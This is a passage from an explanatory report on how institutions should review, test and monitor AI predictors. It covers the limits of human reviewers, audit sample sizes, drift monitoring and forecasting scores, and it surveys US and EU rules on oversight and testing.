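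The two rankings may differ because different people produced them. All the experts could name a risk as a concern, but only those who said they knew about it rated its severity. Specialists may have been less alarmed by overreliance than the other experts were. The severity scale may also have missed what worried respondents. It covered the five years to 2030 and measured harms such as deaths, financial losses and violations of rights. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may find it easier to imagine a security disaster than a gradual social change. One expert wrote that overreliance "evolves silently" and is "extremely difficult to reverse once institutionalized".

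The experts gave all 24 risks, including those ranked low, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent it. Either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, because the respondents were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues also note that experts in a subject often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

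The survey treated "loss of human agency", which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, as a separate risk. One expert chose it as a top concern and expected it to be neglected over the next five years. The expert thought the worst harm might come later, but that the best chance of preventing it could fall within those years.

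## Does a human reviewer catch the AI's mistakes?

Institutions often promise that a person will review every AI prediction before anyone acts on it. In experiments, reviewers catch some of the AI's mistakes, miss many others, and overrule some predictions that were right. People usually do better with an AI's help than alone, but when the AI is more accurate than they are, the two together usually do worse than the AI alone.

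### What a reviewer needs

To catch an AI's mistake, a reviewer needs information that the AI lacked or misread. A doctor can get it by examining the patient, but a clerk who sees only a risk score can do little except agree or guess. The reviewer also needs time to use the information and the authority to act on it. The Patriot crew, with 60 seconds to decide, did not have enough time. Staff who may override a system but have to justify every override to a manager have less authority than the rules suggest.

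The reviewer's mistakes also have to differ from the AI's. A radiologist who finds 80% of all tumours might find only 10% of those the AI missed, because both tend to miss tumours that look faint on the image. Her overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes she would catch.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared which questions ordinary people and GPT-5-mini answered correctly, on topics ranging from science to spotting deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, and a majority vote of the people got 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so always picking the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78% at most.

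### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches assume abilities that people mostly lack. An agency can avoid a limit on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people override the predictions that are wrong. None of the seven documents that call for "meaningful" input defines it precisely.

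Green cites police in London, who judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges overruled risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing. Green thinks the problem is the reviewer's job. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

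He also argues that these policies shift blame onto the reviewers. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the system also blamed the officers. But the officers had not chosen the system, which the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes requiring agencies to show in writing, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that staff can really oversee it. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. This would work only if agencies disclosed how their systems operate. The Robodebt proposal that went to the Australian cabinet, for example, did not mention income averaging.

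His evidence is mixed and predates today's language models. He cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Reviewers may sometimes be effective, so the safer conclusion is that an agency can't assume its own are.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

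Whether combining people with AI improved accuracy depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
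| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. If so, reviewers are least reliable on tasks that people do badly, which are the tasks where institutions have the strongest reason to use AI.

The comparison probably exaggerates the combinations' shortfall somewhat, because it uses the score of whichever did better in each experiment, the human or the AI. An institution might not know in advance which that would be, and chance inflates the higher of two scores. But this can't explain why results were so much worse when the AI was ahead.

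Results for newer AI are similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some details may be wrong.

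### Six ways to help a reviewer

The experiments below mostly measure overtrust by how often people accept wrong answers, and undertrust by how often they reject right ones. Few measure time well.

Showing people the AI's suggestions reduces undertrust more than overtrust. Xu and colleagues took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. People benefited mainly by adopting correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

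A reviewer who has to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's cannot copy it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that forcing people to think about a problem in ways like this reduced overtrust, but people found the most effective versions frustrating (described in Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). Questions that come after the AI's output may help less. When Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review AI writing plans, prompts about the plan's assumptions or about what might go wrong did not significantly reduce missed errors compared with no prompt.

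Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer may also trust it too little. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles and then saw the answers of an AI they were told was right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37% to only 50%, and the more confident they had been, the less likely they were to switch. Nobody in the experiment saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell from it how much the order mattered. Deciding first also requires the reviewer to do the whole task, so the institution saves no labour.

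**Evidence without a verdict.** In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences with help from a fact-checking AI. For 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence, some people saw only its search results and quotations from web pages, not its verdict. Where the verdict was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% for people without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate where it was wrong.

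Showing raters only the evidence therefore reduced undertrust without increasing overtrust, which is a rare result. But the benefit had disappeared by a later round, when the raters had more practice, and by then showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. Raters who saw the evidence took about four minutes per sentence, but the study had no clean comparison with the time taken without it.

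People sometimes accept an AI's wrong answers even when they can check the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let 208 people open the documents behind an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Participants chose to use the verdict 35.7% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73.4% when it was right.

**Confidence displays.** Showing reviewers how confident the AI is takes almost none of their time, but the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's verdict with a confidence score did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. In a second set of visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that people corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors when they saw its probabilities and 16.2% when they saw its explanations, but with 20 people per group the difference could be chance. A display can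 help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. On Xu and colleagues' deception questions, the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than guessing (AUROC of about 0.5).

The effect of explanations depends on the task. In the experiment with 27 people, adding an explanation to the AI's answer left accuracy unchanged but made people more confident. On logic problems from a law-school entrance test, explanations written by a language model raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. People followed more of the right answers (89% instead of 63%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (48% instead of 28%), though more than half of the AI's errors still went uncorrected. Perhaps readers can check a verbal argument step by step, whereas a description of a visual pattern gives them less to check.

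People may also rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 83% of people who got no explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57% of those who got one. But explanations made no significant difference to how often people used wrong verdicts.

**Changed incentives.** Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the cost of effort. Someone who wants to maximise their payoff will accept the AI's answer if

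$$P_{\text{AI}}\ \ge\ P_{\text{H}}-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

where the *P*s are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of solving the problem, γ the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and solving takes a penny's worth of effort, someone who would be right 80% of the time does best to accept an AI that is right only 64% of the time.

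In a later experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images under different pay schemes. On images that people tend to classify better than the AI, a bonus for solving those on which the AI had low confidence raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. The paper reports this difference as highly significant, which is hard to reconcile with 60 people per group. The difference is a quarter of a standard deviation, and with groups of that size, one at least that large would normally arise by chance about one time in six.

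The bonus clearly made people rely on the AI less, even on images where the AI was better. On those images, they accepted its answer without trying the problem themselves 52% of the time, down from 73%. Overall accuracy rose by one point, but people finished fewer images in five minutes (23.6 instead of 25.4), so they got roughly 15.4 right instead of 16.3. A flat bonus for solving any image lowered accuracy, and some people collected it by choosing to "solve" an image and then submitting the AI's answer.

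An AI can decide the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to people. Jain and colleagues' AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences but on only 60.5% of the 280 it was least sure of. A majority vote of several people got 71.3% of those 280 right, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the people also saw the AI's evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they scored, so these gains may be slightly too high. When Xu and colleagues tried this approach, accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points, too little for their study to distinguish from no effect.

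This method saves the most time, since people saw only 15% of the sentences in Jain and colleagues' study. It also limits undertrust, because nobody can overrule the AI on the other 85%. But about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in sentences it was confident about, which reviewers never saw and so could not correct.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

As an AI improves, a reviewer whose own performance stays the same can begin to introduce more errors than she corrects. Suppose she corrects half of the AI's wrong answers and mistakenly overrules 5% of its right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases as the AI becomes more accurate.

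| AI's errors before review | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

With the best AI, 49 of the reviewer's 59 overrides are mistakes because the AI is rarely wrong, just as most alarms for a rare disease are false. On these figures, a hospital would minimize errors by ending human review once the AI is wrong in fewer than about 9% of cases.

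But some errors are worse than others. Suppose each of the ten errors the reviewer corrects would have killed a patient, while each of the 49 she introduces leads to an unnecessary scan. Her review is then extremely valuable, even though it nearly triples the number of errors. An institution would remove her if it counted only errors, and might let her overrule the AI on everything if it considered only the lives she saved.

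The hospital could instead treat her disagreement as a reason to look again. If a senior team examined the 59 disputed cases, only 6% of all cases, and got 95% of them right, it would correct nine or ten errors and introduce two or three, leaving about 13. This assumes that the reviewer keeps catching half of the errors, which is optimistic when the AI errs in only one case in 50. A second look also takes time, which an air-defence crew may not have.

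### Approving each case or studying a sample

Suppose an office has to approve 10,000 predictions a month and spends one minute on each, which takes about 167 hours. In the same time, staff could investigate 167 randomly chosen cases for an hour each. If the AI is wrong 3% of the time, they would find about five errors and leave nearly 300 uncorrected for now. But an hour is long enough to call an employer or examine original records, and the five errors might have a common cause, such as a mistake in how the system handles people with two jobs. Fixing that mistake could prevent many more errors than one-minute reviews would catch.

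Some faults are almost impossible to detect from a single case. Obermeyer and colleagues found the racial bias in the hospital algorithm by comparing thousands of patients. A doctor looking at one patient's score could hardly have noticed it.

Reviewers who check only a sample of the AI's decisions cannot protect people whose cases they don't examine. Having a person approve each case therefore makes more sense for surgery or an air strike, where a mistake is irreversible and each decision justifies scrutiny. For large numbers of reversible decisions, sampling seems to be a better use of the same staff, especially if people can appeal easily. No experiment seems to have compared the two approaches directly.

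### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

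The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The Act also requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, which answers part of Green's criticism, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. In Skitka and colleagues' flight simulations, neither a warning nor a co-pilot stopped students from following wrong instructions, so the value of having two people check a face depends heavily on whether they work separately.

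### Does human review make a system low-impact?

A US government agency can use human review as a reason to avoid safeguards. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to assess the effects of "high-impact" AI, train the staff who use it and let affected people appeal. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

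In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, criticises how the Department of Homeland Security applies this definition. The department says several tools that the policy presumes to be high-impact are not, because its staff do not rely entirely on their output. One is a surveillance tower that scans the border and alerts agents when it detects a person. The department argues that the AI only detects the presence of things it was trained to spot. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

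The department has a reasonable point about false alarms, since an agent who arrives and finds a cow will not make an arrest. But the policy's test is whether the output is a principal basis for an action, which is a much lower standard than complete reliance. If agents go where the tower's alerts direct them, the alerts are a principal basis for those trips, even if the agents decide for themselves whom to arrest.

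Froude's broader argument, that people cannot review an AI's output without being influenced by it, goes too far. Any advice is meant to have some influence, and that does not make it a principal basis for the decision. An agency can measure how much influence a tool has, for example by withholding its output from some staff at random and comparing their decisions with those of the others. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, similarly urges agencies to run pilots that examine how fraud investigators actually use risk scores. Counting how often staff disagree with a tool would not show how much it influences them, because they might agree with it after careful checks or after none. Under Green's proposal, an agency would need evidence that its reviewers were effective before it could adopt the tool.

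## What testing and monitoring would reveal a failing predictor?

No single test reveals every way a predictor can fail, so an institution needs a series of tests, from before it buys the predictor until it stops using it. Suppose a hospital sends 2,000 emergency patients home each month. Its nurses have time to phone 200 of them the next day to check on them, and doctors choose which patients to call. A company offers the hospital a model that estimates each patient's chance of an emergency admission to any hospital within 30 days.

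### Before the purchase

The hospital should first write down the decision the model will change, which here is who gets the 200 calls. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians, puts this first among seven questions to ask about a medical AI tool. A risk score that leads to no particular action only adds another number to a crowded medical record.

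The hospital also needs a baseline. Suppose that when doctors choose whom to call, 7% of the patients who get no call are later admitted. The model has to beat that rate and any cheaper tools. Abdelqader and colleagues give the example of a model with an AUROC of 0.85, which is only slightly better than the 0.83 of the existing, free risk score. AI forecasters need the same comparison. The review of forecasting agents by Xu and colleagues cites a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

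Finally, the hospital should set a failure limit while it is still easy to stop using the model. Suppose the company says that only 5% of the patients its model does not select for a call will be admitted. If the old method's rate was 7%, that is the natural limit. Switching the model off at 6% would be undertrusting it, because it would still be better than the old method.

### Later patients and other places

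The company's tests show how the model performed on the company's data. The hospital can run the model on its own patients from last year, whose data wasn't used to build it, and check whether the 5% figure holds for them.

A hospital can test a vendor's model even if the vendor refuses to reveal how it works. OMB, the White House budget office, tells federal agencies in this position to query the AI and observe its outputs, or to give the vendor test data and get back the results. The second method is weaker if the data include the outcomes, because the vendor could adjust the model to fit them. The hospital should send the records without the outcomes and score the predictions itself.

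A forecaster built on a language model should be tested on events after the model's release. Developers publish a date at which a model's knowledge supposedly ends, but Paleka and colleagues found signs that one version of GPT-4o had information from after its official date of October 2023. When they told it that the date was November, it described a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. This might have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a visit, but starting the test at the release date mostly avoids the problem.

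Old records also make a model look more accurate than it would be in use, because they contain results that would still be missing from a live record. If a nurse takes blood at noon and the result arrives at three, the archive may file it under noon. A test of the model's noon prediction would then include a result that nobody had at noon.

### The silent run, the trial and the stages

A silent run, like the one Mass General Brigham did with a sepsis model, exposes such problems because the model has to work with live data. The doctors keep choosing 200 patients a month without seeing the model's choices, so the hospital can compare the two. Suppose 30% of the patients the model chose are admitted within 30 days, compared with 10% of those the doctors chose. The calls may have prevented some admissions among the doctors' patients, but to explain the gap, they would have had to prevent two-thirds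 of the admissions that would otherwise have happened.

The model is therefore better at finding patients at risk, but a phone call might not help them. Access to an accurate model does not always help its users either. Abdelqader and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which doctors with a language model diagnosed no better than doctors with ordinary resources, although the model alone did better than both groups. The hospital needs a trial that compares admissions between patients whose nurses see the score and similar patients whose nurses do not.

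Suppose the hospital hopes that acting on the score will cut admissions among high-risk patients from 30% to 25%. The number of patients it needs in each group is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.30\times 0.70+0.25\times 0.75)}{(0.30-0.25)^2}\approx 1{,}250$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The model flags 200 patients a month, so the trial takes a little over a year. A hospital a tenth of the size would need about ten years, so it would do better to join a trial with other hospitals.

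Testing costs money and delays any benefit to patients. If the model works as hoped, it prevents ten admissions a month, so a six-month silent run would mean 60 admissions that it could have prevented. A needless phone call does little harm, so this hospital could reasonably keep the silent run short and start the trial early. It should move much more slowly with a model that decides who leaves intensive care.

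After the trial, the hospital can introduce the model one department at a time. If each stage lasts long enough for outcomes to arrive, here at least two months, the hospital avoids Zillow's mistake of expanding faster than it learned how good its forecasts were. If the hospital also chooses the order of departments at random, those still waiting provide a comparison group.

### What to watch once the model is in use

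The quickest check is for input drift, a change in the data that go into the model. It needs no outcomes, so it can work on the first day. If a laboratory switches its glucose readings from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, every number falls by a factor of 18, and a simple monitor will notice. A common measure for slower changes is the population stability index, which lenders use:

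$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of cases in group *i* when the institution tested the model, and $a_i$ is the share now. If patients over 65 rise from 30% to 45% of cases, the index is about 0.10. By convention, lenders treat anything below 0.1 as stable and anything above 0.25 as a serious shift.

Input drift is only a reason to look further, because the model may still predict well for older patients. It can also fail while its inputs look normal, for instance if a new virus makes an ordinary cough more dangerous. Abdelqader and colleagues note that models built before COVID-19 performed unpredictably during the pandemic.

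Tracking calibration over time is a more direct check. Each month the hospital sorts patients into bands by predicted risk and compares the predicted rate in each band with the actual rate. If patients with a predicted risk of about 5% are admitted 8% of the time, month after month, the model is understating their risk, whatever the cause. The hospital can often correct the probabilities without replacing the model.

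But the hospital can't finish scoring January's patients until March, because it tracks each one for 30 days. For an earlier warning, it can count admissions within seven days and compare January's figure with December's seven-day figure. Using December's 30-day total instead would always make January look good. Lenders also get an earlier warning by counting missed payments in the first three months of a loan instead of waiting years for defaults.

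The hospital should also monitor how staff respond to the model. Abdelqader and colleagues recommend tracking the number of alerts, how often staff override them and how long they take to act. Even a perfectly calibrated model can be useless if nurses have stopped phoning the patients on the list.

### How many decisions to check

The hospital's own records miss patients who were admitted elsewhere. Somebody has to phone each patient or request records to find these admissions, which takes perhaps 15 minutes per patient. The hospital therefore checks a random 200 of the 1,800 patients who got no call each month, and counts an error for each one who had an emergency admission within 30 days.

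At the normal error rate of 5%, it expects ten errors, but chance moves the total up and down by about three. Suppose it raises an alarm at more than 16. The chance of a false alarm in a given month is

$$\sum_{k=17}^{200}\binom{200}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{200-k}\approx 0.024$$

or about one every three and a half years. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the expected number of errors is 20 and the alarm goes off 79% of the time.

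| Checks per month | Alarm at | False alarms at 5% errors | Chance of catching 10% errors | Average wait for the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | More than 16 errors | 2.4% of months | 79% | 1.3 months |
| 20 | More than 3 errors | 1.6% of months | 13% | 7.5 months |
| 20 | More than 2 errors | 7.5% of months | 32% | 3.1 months |

With 20 checks, the hospital expects one error in a normal month and two in a bad one, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. It can therefore have few false alarms or a fair chance of catching the problem, but not both. While the error rate is 10%, the model misses 90 more patients a month than usual. On average, about 110 extra patients go without a call before the larger audit raises an alarm, compared with about 680 for the smaller audit with the stricter threshold.

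Checking twenty cases is enough to reveal a predictor that is usually wrong. It would have exposed Michigan's fraud accusations, most of which were wrong. An institution needs to check more cases to detect smaller changes in accuracy.

Even with 200 checks a month, the monthly alarm detects a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%, the hospital's failure limit, in only 24% of months. Keeping a running total improves detection. Over six months the hospital checks 1,200 decisions, and an alarm set at more than 75 errors detects a 7% error rate over 80% of the time, with about a 2% chance of a false alarm. A sensible policy uses both alarms, the monthly one for sudden failures and the six-month one for slow decline.

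An average can also hide a failure that affects few people. Suppose 5% of patients speak little English and the model's error rate for them rises from 5% to 25%. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 6%, which probably wouldn't trigger either alarm. To detect this failure, the hospital would have to check extra patients from that group. The table also assumes that errors are independent, but many patients return at once in a bad flu week, so false alarms will be somewhat more common than it shows.

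### Withheld predictions

The audit covers patients who got no call. Patients who did get one are harder to learn from, because the call may have changed the outcome. Suppose the admission rate among them falls from 25% to 15%. The nurses may have become better at helping, or the model may now be flagging healthier people. These explanations require opposite responses, and the hospital can't tell from its ordinary data which is right.

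To check whether the model has got worse, the hospital can hide the score for a random 10% of flagged patients and let staff treat them as they would have without it. If 30% of these patients are still admitted, the model is as accurate as before and the calls are helping more. If only 18% are, the model has got worse. The company can also use data from these patients to retrain the model, because the calls have not affected their outcomes.

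In the example, hiding 20 flagged scores a month leads to about 12 avoidable admissions a year. In return, the hospital learns the untreated admission rate to within about six percentage points over that year, which is enough to detect a fall from 30% to 18% but not a small decline.

Whether hiding scores is fair to the 12 patients depends partly on whether a trial has shown that the model helps. Before then, hiding a score deprives nobody of a known benefit. Afterwards it does, and the hospital has to justify it by arguing that a model nobody can check may eventually fail many more patients. That argument gets weaker as the harm from hiding a score gets more serious. For phone calls, an ethics committee might accept hiding 10% of scores in the first year and 2% after several years of stable results, as long as patients know about the policy and staff always see the very highest scores. For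 an alarm that saves lives, the hospital could hide only scores close to the cut-off, where staff are least sure that acting helps, but it would then learn little about the patients at highest risk. If even that is unacceptable, it has to settle for weaker evidence, such as comparing patients just above the cut-off with those just below it.

### Stopping

An alarm is useless unless somebody has to act on it. The hospital should decide in advance who can switch the model off and what happens after an alarm. For example, it could require staff to check a larger sample within two weeks and suspend the model if that confirms the problem. In most institutions, nothing happens when a test is missing. To change that, permission to use the model could expire every year unless its owner presents new evidence, so a missing test would lead to the model's removal.

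When the vendor updates the model, the hospital should repeat part of the testing sequence. The old results don't describe the new version, so the hospital should run it silently beside the old one on the same patients. The contract has to require notice of updates, because a vendor that runs the model on its own computers can change it without the hospital knowing.

The hospital can safely stop using the model only if its staff can work without it. It can test this with a fallback drill, turning the model off without warning on one day each quarter and having doctors choose whom to call. One day is too short to measure the doctors' accuracy, but it will show whether they still know how to draw up the list and whether the nurses can get it without the software. If the drill goes badly, switching off a mediocre model might do more harm than keeping it for another month.

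### A public record of forecasts

Forecasts of elections, wars and prices can go into a public record like ForecastBench's, which lets buyers compare vendors. The record must include every forecast with its date, or a vendor could publish only its successes.

It also needs a proper scoring rule, one under which forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper. If the real chance of an event is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

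$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. Exaggeration in either direction makes it worse.

But a proper score does not stop people from gambling for first place. Suppose 100 questions all depend on the same 50-50 election. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question at 90% or 10% to match, which gives a score of 0.01 or 0.81 with equal chances. The gambler's average is worse (0.41), but he beats the honest forecaster half the time. Paleka and colleagues warn that forecasting benchmarks can reward this strategy. A ministry that buys from the top-ranked vendor may therefore choose one that was only lucky. It should prefer vendors that have done well across many unrelated events.

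### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

A water authority that wants to know whether a city will run short of water by 2050 cannot wait until then to check a forecast. It can still run partial tests, which are better at exposing bad forecasts than at confirming good ones.

One is to ask related questions and see whether the answers fit together. Suppose an AI forecaster puts the chance of a shortage at 40%. Asked separately, it gives a 50% chance that the city's population will grow by a fifth, a 50% chance of a shortage if it does, and a 10% chance if it does not. These answers imply

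$$0.5\times 0.5+0.5\times 0.1=30\%$$

so at least one of the four is wrong. Passing this test proves little, because a forecaster can be consistently mistaken.

A forecast's revisions can also reveal a failing predictor. They should be unpredictable, since a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now. Large swings are suspicious too. If a forecast starts at *p*, the squares of all its revisions, including the last one to 0 or 1, should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is 0.16 for a forecast of 20%. If an AI goes from 20% to 60% and back twice in a year, the total is already 0.64, four times the expected average. One such case could be bad luck, but the same pattern across 50 questions means that the AI overreacts to news.

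The authority can also score the AI's predictions of short-term indicators, such as next year's rainfall, water use and population. Large errors would be a reason to put little trust in its forecast for 2050, while accurate predictions would justify somewhat more trust. Even then, a shortage might depend on something the indicators miss, such as a treaty with an upstream country. Comparing rival forecasters that use different data and methods helps most when they disagree, because the authority then knows that the answer depends on assumptions it should examine.

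None of these tests is nearly as informative as a track record, so the authority should limit how much its decision depends on one forecast. It could ask whether it would still build a €500 million reservoir if the chance of a shortage were 20% instead of 40%. If so, the exact forecast hardly matters. If not, it might buy the land now for €10 million and decide whether to build in 2032, when it will know more. Doing nothing until the forecast is proven would also be risky, because there might be a shortage.

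### How often institutions test

American hospitals provide the best figures. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their medical records in 2024. The table shows how many of those hospitals had evaluated it on their own data.

| | At least a few models | All or most models | Didn't know |
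|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year, and the share that checked them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. An earlier study of the 2023 data, reported by MedTech Dive, found 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, so it probably also counted only hospitals that checked all or most of their models.

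These numbers probably overstate how well hospitals monitor their tools. Hospitals reported on themselves, only about half of those surveyed replied, and nobody checked what they meant by "monitoring", which could be a monthly audit or a glance at a dashboard. The survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's technology, so it is worrying that 15 to 21% of respondents didn't know. Abdelqader and colleagues state that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. They give no figure, but their claim is compatible with the survey if much of the reported monitoring is superficial.

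The hospitals with the least money and staff test least. Among independent hospitals, 41% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of those in larger systems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that built their own models were also more likely to test them than hospitals that used models from their health record vendor. If a model built elsewhere is less likely to fit local patients, the vendors' models need more testing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that the hospitals with the most robust evaluation tended to adopt generative AI more slowly, although careful hospitals might do both without one causing the other.

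Much less is known about companies. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks, as did an estimated 62% of the 1,000 largest (confidence interval 54 to 70%). Over half of all acknowledgements concerned just five risks, which included discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy but not overreliance.

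The study measures what companies say in public, which is a poor guide to what they test, because a bank may validate every model without disclosing it and another company may publish a paragraph about responsible AI without validating anything. Saeri and colleagues do establish that an investor or customer usually cannot find out what a company tests.

### What the rules require

Banks have the longest experience with such rules. For 15 years the main American standard was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter on the risks of relying on models. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It describes most of the sequence above: a clear statement of purpose, tests on later data, validation before first use, comparison of predictions with outcomes, and monitoring as conditions change. It also recommends "effective challenge"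 from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed.

However, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing quickly, though regulators planned to ask for public comment on them, according to KPMG (2026). Until regulators issue something more specific, a bank that replaces a conventional credit model with a language model loses detailed guidance and has only a general instruction to manage its risks.

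In Europe, both sellers and users of high-risk systems have monitoring duties. Sellers must collect and analyse data on their systems' performance "throughout their lifetime", according to Article 72 as given by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Users must monitor the systems and keep their logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Users who have reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or rights must tell the seller and the authorities and suspend its use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. Six months of logs would be enough for the hospital in the example, but a lender should keep them for longer because it may need several years to learn who defaults.

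In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to postpone these duties, along with those on human oversight, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, three months before the first companies need one. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption fits badly with the purpose of monitoring, because a model whose design stays the same can still fail through drift as the world changes around it.

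The US Office of Management and Budget already requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before launch in ways that reflect expected real-world results, compare it with their existing process, have it reviewed by someone who did not help develop it, and continue monitoring it. A named official must sign to accept the risk. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, although it can grant itself a waiver, and small pilots are exempt.

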